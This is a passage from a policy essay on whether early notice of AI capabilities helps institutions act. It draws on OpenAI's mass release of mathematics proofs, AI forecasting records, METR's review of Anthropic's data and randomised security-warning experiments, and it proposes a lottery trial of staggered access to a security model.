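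Part of the gap also existed because people hadn't thought to try certain problems on public models. After OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared in August, people gave one of its problems, from group theory, to models that were already public. Two of those models solved it in an ordinary chat window, as Zvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Knowing that AI could solve the problem was a useful hint, since few people would otherwise have tried. Mathematicians had therefore had access to some of this ability for a while without realising it.

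### Two weeks' notice of 372 results

In the terms used at the start, OpenAI gave mathematicians notice of the October release without evidence. By 23 September, 13 days before the release, the company had revealed that its model had solved more than 100 problems. But it didn't identify them, so mathematicians could not tell whether to stop work on a particular problem.

Mathematicians could use that time to advise on how to publish. Earlier in September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and their field. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. They instead formed an independent group of nine, called AGMAI, which takes no payment from AI companies and has no power over the companies' decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes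 that members signed nothing limiting what they could say publicly, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements. OpenAI made clear that the group would not advise on how fast the company pursued new results, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

AGMAI gathered more than 600 replies from mathematicians and published its recommendations on 29 September, about a week after its launch. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It asked companies that continued to publish significant results as soon as possible, with readable proofs and proper credit for earlier ideas. It also asked them to give the prompts, time and estimated cost for each result, and to report how many similar problems the model had failed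 to solve.

OpenAI followed some of this advice a week later. It reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of how the model had worked. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for mathematics at this level.

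OpenAI didn't follow the group's first request. It argued that it needed to keep testing internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. The nine well-known mathematicians had agreed on standards within two weeks, but they could not make OpenAI accept the one that would have changed its research.

### What mathematicians wanted and what they got

Many mathematicians complained that they could not learn from the proofs in the release, which contained 722 papers. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read the October paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

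Lean can establish that a result is true without making it easier to understand. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that one OpenAI paper explained routine steps at length and then introduced the crucial idea deep in the text, as if it were obvious. For Navier–Stokes, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the argument in the paper, so readers who wanted to learn the method had to work out which one to study. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggested its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

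Other complaints were about credit and power. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from them. OpenAI denied using their data or ideas. In August, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio had told Scientific American (2026) that OpenAI should meet the same academic standards as other researchers. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called it "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reported that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared the association's post.

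OpenAI offered money, tools and a larger role for outside experts. It contributed $5 million to a $15 million programme with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which will pay for workshops on AI-generated results, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026). That is a modest sum for understanding hundreds of results, given that the computing for Navier–Stokes alone cost millions. In November the company also offered 200,000 academic researchers free use of its frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Science* page.

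OpenAI asked experts how to publish each of the 26 October results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data" that people still have to turn into knowledge. OpenAI released the mathematics immediately. It also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, and asked a group that included the people who proposed the hypothesis to explain the disproof. A group of five physicists received a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical basis of particle physics and could decide whether to publish it.

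OpenAI doesn't pay these experts, but they can speak freely because it didn't ask them to sign confidentiality agreements, according to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company won't seek academic credit for the discoveries, and that the people who explain them will get credit for their own writing.

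The physicists want to be sure the proof is correct before they release it, and some mathematicians objected to the secrecy. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had faced criticism for publishing hundreds of papers that nobody could follow. Avoiding both complaints is hard when a model can write a thousand pages faster than five experts can read them.

### Whether more notice would have helped

Schools that still have no settled policy after years of open exposure to AI probably need staff, evidence and the authority to decide more than they need a few weeks of private notice. A confidential briefing about ChatGPT in September 2022 would have given New York time to plan for the first term, but it would not have produced the missing studies or paid for teacher training in poorer districts. No one has reported that STOC got any special warning, but it had a committee that could change the rules.

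The slow response of schools is weak evidence about how a hospital would use the same notice, because schools, universities and mathematicians faced weaker deadlines than a bank or hospital. A school that takes another year to write an AI policy may teach its students less well, but criminals don't break in on the day a model comes out. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws within weeks of getting Mythos Preview because it knew what to fix and why delay was dangerous. STOC also moved faster than schools when it had a date to meet.

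Schools also had to settle a disagreement about what students should learn for themselves, which more time doesn't necessarily resolve. By contrast, nearly everyone agrees that a hospital should repair a serious flaw in its software. The models also kept improving during the four years schools had to adapt, and each improvement could make the previous year's policy out of date.

Specific early notice could still have helped individual mathematicians a good deal. A student working on one of the 372 problems could have saved up to five weeks by learning of the solution when OpenAI did. OpenAI would only have needed to publish a list of the problems, which it could have done in September while it was still preparing the papers.

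## What forecasts, exercises and experiments show about advance information

Early information helps an institution only if someone there believes it, decides what to do and does it. Forecasters and AI evaluators have left good records of what they believed and when they changed their minds. Tabletop exercises record what people say they would do. There is much less evidence on whether people act, and the best of it comes from experiments with ordinary software warnings.

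### How well people predicted AI progress

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, but both underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

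| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Despite their good forecasting records, the superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four questions, perhaps because they expected slow change, which is a good assumption in most other fields.

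Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 people with what happened. Nearly three-quarters of the forecasters said they had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
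| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters' largest benchmark error was on hacking, the capability that banks and hospitals most need to know about. Many had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. An institution that relied on these forecasts would have had a good idea of AI's progress in mathematics but underestimated the risk of misuse.

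The forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but only about 0.6% did. People who follow AI closely may also overestimate how much a hospital board has heard about it.

Some people also had advance notice of a new model when they answered the survey, because OpenAI previewed o3 while the survey was open. The preview raised the best known FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best known SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated the figures in the survey several weeks after it opened. Even so, some people started from 55% when they explained their SWE-bench forecasts. Comparing the forecasts from before and after the update would be an easy way to measure how much the notice improved them.

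Long-range forecasts can go out of date quickly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a regular survey of experts, the median respondent in late 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than a year later. The experts had thought the event more likely than not, but if they had spread that 60% evenly over the 15 years, they would have given it only about a 4% chance in the first year. Murphy and colleagues note that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Those executives could see unreleased models, though they also had products to sell.

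Institutions can also misread a forecast. A report from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel originally gave a 23% probability for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute clarified after readers objected that experts had been asked what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match. The 23% was an estimate of that share, so a planner would have been wrong to treat it as the chance of rapid progress.

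Having underestimated AI progress before doesn't fully stop forecasters from doing it again. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete about half of software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time could do the same for tasks of about five hours. By 5 March a newer model had reached about 12 hours (plausible range 5 to 66). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Measured in doublings, more than half of the growth she had expected for the year had happened in under two months.

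### Evaluators who saw the internal data

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the clearest case of outsiders changing their minds after seeing private evidence. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos had made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replied that this would radically shorten its author's forecasts if true, but that the evidence was extremely limited. The post asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let a third party review it privately. In May, Todd reviewed the public data in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was "too early to tell".

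METR (2026) was also sceptical that month, concluding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its earlier research on how badly people judge their own productivity.

METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Its staff had thought a marked acceleration in AI progress would be surprising, because AI research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. By the end, most of the staff on the project believed progress had roughly doubled in speed, though METR reports that they still disagreed among themselves. Their view of what might slow progress changed several times as they received more detailed information, so they could have reached a different conclusion in less time.

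Private data also changed how METR read a public document, Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the models the company had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could not have reached that view with much confidence.

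METR's findings then changed the views of the AI Futures Project, which had not seen the data and had updated its forecasts less than three months earlier. Even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026, the speedup the group inferred from METR's report. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had previously given even odds that an AI researcher better than the best humans would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect such an AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

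Others changed their minds by different amounts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, although she had not seen the unredacted version. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress down.

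Zvi thinks these people should have known already. He points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks whether people really needed METR to make them believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling them. Apparently many did, because outsiders had good reason to discount figures from a company preparing to sell shares, while METR had no such interest. A developer that wants a bank to believe its warning may do better to have an independent evaluator confirm it than to publish more claims of its own.

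The AI Futures Project, Cotra and Davidson all changed their minds in response to the same METR investigation, so their agreement does not provide three separate confirmations. If METR misread the data, all three are probably wrong in the same direction. METR acknowledges that, because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

Using a model can be as persuasive as seeing private data. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". He changed his mind without a confidential briefing, which supports the argument for gradual public release.

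There is little evidence of how people acted on their new beliefs. The AI Futures Project responded to METR's report by urging companies to pause or slow frontier development. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, had told Sky News in February that he had stopped paying into a pension since understanding the trend in AI, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, but its managers already had the internal data, so METR's report may not have affected that decision. No bank, hospital or school is known to have changed a plan because of the report.

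### What people do in exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play through an invented crisis and decide how to respond. In Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running exercises about AI, teams play governments and technology companies over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the recollections of people who ran 43 games over four years.

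Governments in the games tended to act late. Even when they tried to act early, their policies were often too weak for the speed of AI progress. AI became the deciding issue in American presidential elections in only a few games, near the end. Teams that took strong action on safety early sometimes moved on to other goals in later turns. Real governments could make the same mistake after a busy year like 2026, especially if no visible harm follows the first warnings.

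The games are weak evidence that governments would be late, because the designers built part of that result into the rules by having companies race ahead unless governments intervened. Players' later loss of interest in safety is more informative, since the rules did not require it. But facilitators may remember the most dramatic games best, and the players did not face voters, budgets or a real attack.

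An exercise can also let people practise with a capability before they have it. In March 2026 METR described a two-hour session in which its researchers pretended to have AI that could handle tasks of about 200 hours, or five working weeks. That was roughly 17 times the estimate for the best measured model that month. A hospital's security team could run a similar exercise in an afternoon, with one group playing attackers who have the next generation of hacking models. The team would need only a description of the capability, which a developer could write without giving anyone access to the model.

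In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises on security incidents involving AI systems, with about 150 participants from government, industry and other countries. The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025, drew on these exercises and sets out how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. The playbook shows that CISA acted on the exercises, but not that the participants changed their own systems or would respond faster next time. CISA could test whether they respond faster by timing the same organisations in a similar exercise a year later.

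*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that government exercises and scenarios often have little effect because nobody turns them into a list of things the government must be able to do. Britain's *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, explores possible futures but puts little emphasis on what the state would need to do in them. The paper proposes assessing whether a government can verify a claim about AI, compel a company to act, receive a warning and respond to it. A government must pass each test separately, and the ratings are not averaged, so being excellent at verifying claims does not make up for having nobody to receive a warning. Services Australia, whose mailbox was checked once a day, would have had trouble passing the test for receiving warnings.

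This approach helps when officials disagree about how likely a disaster is. If several very different scenarios all require a staffed contact point, a government can set one up before deciding which scenario to believe. Britain already has a process for this kind of assessment, the National Capabilities Assessment. According to the paper, it is the country's only current route for preparing for a sudden AI crisis, because the national risk register treats AI as a slow, long-term risk.

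### Randomised evidence on warnings

Unlike forecasts and exercises, a randomised experiment can separate the effect of information from the effect of being the kind of person who seeks it out, because chance decides who gets the information. Researchers do not appear to have run such an experiment by giving institutions early notice of an AI capability and then measuring what the institutions did.

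Experiments on AI more often measure attitudes to hypothetical cases. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine working at a company whose most advanced model had feelings. It randomly told some participants that safeguards against the model's suffering existed and others that there were none, then asked how much they supported the project. Among 178 AI researchers who received neither message, 54% supported it. This design can measure how information changes opinions, but participants did not have to spend money or change a system.

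The best substitute comes from cybersecurity, where researchers can check from outside whether an organisation has made a repair. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read private data from a server's memory, became public in April 2014. A patch was available immediately, but many servers remained vulnerable weeks later. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) found about 150,000 of these servers, emailed the operators of a randomly chosen group, and delayed emailing the rest. When they scanned the servers again, 39.5% of the emailed group had patched, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed.

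The warning led to about one extra repair for every eight vulnerable servers, a large effect for an email. But about 60% of the servers whose operators received it were still open to attack, even though the flaw was widely known and the patch was free.

Li and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested which warnings work best by varying who received them and how much detail they contained. Detailed messages sent directly to the people responsible were the most effective. They led an additional 11% of contacts to fix the problem, compared with sending nothing, but most of the contacts who were warned still did nothing.

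These results are only an analogy for notice about AI. The operators had a named flaw and usually a known fix, whereas a hospital that hears "the next model is much better at hacking" has to work out what to do, which suggests that notice about AI would have a smaller effect. But the emails came from academics whom the recipients had probably never heard of, and a letter from a regulator would be harder to ignore. The experiments support sending warnings to a person who can act on them and including enough detail to start work, both of which developers and governments could do now.

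### A trial of staggered access

A developer could run a much better test the next time it offers restricted access to a model. Some suitable organisations usually have to wait anyway, so the developer could choose the order of access by lottery, as suggested earlier for GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Suppose a developer and a government agency invite hospitals, utilities and small banks to apply for a new security model. An independent team checks which applicants can use it safely. Half of those, chosen at random, get the model and a briefing immediately, and the rest get both after 60 days. The team records three outcomes for each organisation.

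| Outcome | What the team measures | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Whether the head of security can name the new capability and the systems it threatens | 14 |
| Stated intention | Whether there is a plan with dates, a budget and named people | 30 |
| Completed action | Whether outside testers, using the same model for the same number of hours, can still find a serious flaw | 60 |

The last measure, an identical test attack on both groups, compares the flaws that remain after repairs. Counting repairs could mislead, because organisations with the model will find more flaws and can easily report more repairs without being any safer than the others. The testers should not know which group an organisation belongs to, and they should tell the organisation about any serious flaw at once.

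The trial would need a fairly large number of organisations. If early access raised the share that passed the final test from 26.8% to 39.5%, the same difference as in the Heartbleed experiment, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.268 × 0.732 + 0.395 × 0.605) / (0.395 − 0.268)² ≈ 212

organisations in each group, or 424 in total. That would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. With 100 in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a much larger improvement, from about 27% to 46%. Several developers could pool their programmes to reach the necessary size.

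Adding a third group that receives the briefing but not the model would separate the effect of notice and evidence from the effect of using the model, and would bring the total to about 636 organisations. This may be the most useful comparison for policy, because a briefing can reach thousands of organisations that could never run the model safely.

Some organisations in the waiting group might put off repairs because they expect a better tool soon, which would make early access look more useful than it is. METR had a similar problem in a trial that randomly assigned whether software developers could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reports that some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and that one finished none of those tasks. The team should therefore compare each organisation's repairs with its own record from before the trial, and include in its results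 any organisations that drop out.

Organisations also affect each other. If a hospital with early access reports a flaw to its software supplier, the supplier's patch will protect hospitals that are still waiting. The lottery should therefore assign all customers of the same main supplier to the same group, which requires more organisations. If each supplier had five customers in the trial, and those customers' results were modestly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the two-group trial would need about 590 organisations.

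The strongest objection is that an organisation could be attacked while it waits for access. A lottery is hard to justify if the developer could safely give everyone access at once, and organisations whose failure would endanger many lives should probably get access first and stay out of the trial. The others would wait no longer than under an ordinary staged programme. Anyone who finds a specific serious flaw should report it immediately, whichever group the affected organisation is in. Sixty days is too short to measure slow work such as replacing old hospital equipment, but a longer wait would be harder to defend.

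A government could start with a cheaper trial that doesn't need a developer's permission. The next time a cybersecurity agency sends a general warning about AI, it could address half the letters to a named executive with a deadline for replying, as the ECB did with banks, and send the other half to the organisation's usual contact address. A month later, the agency could scan both groups' public-facing systems to see which letters led to more repairs.
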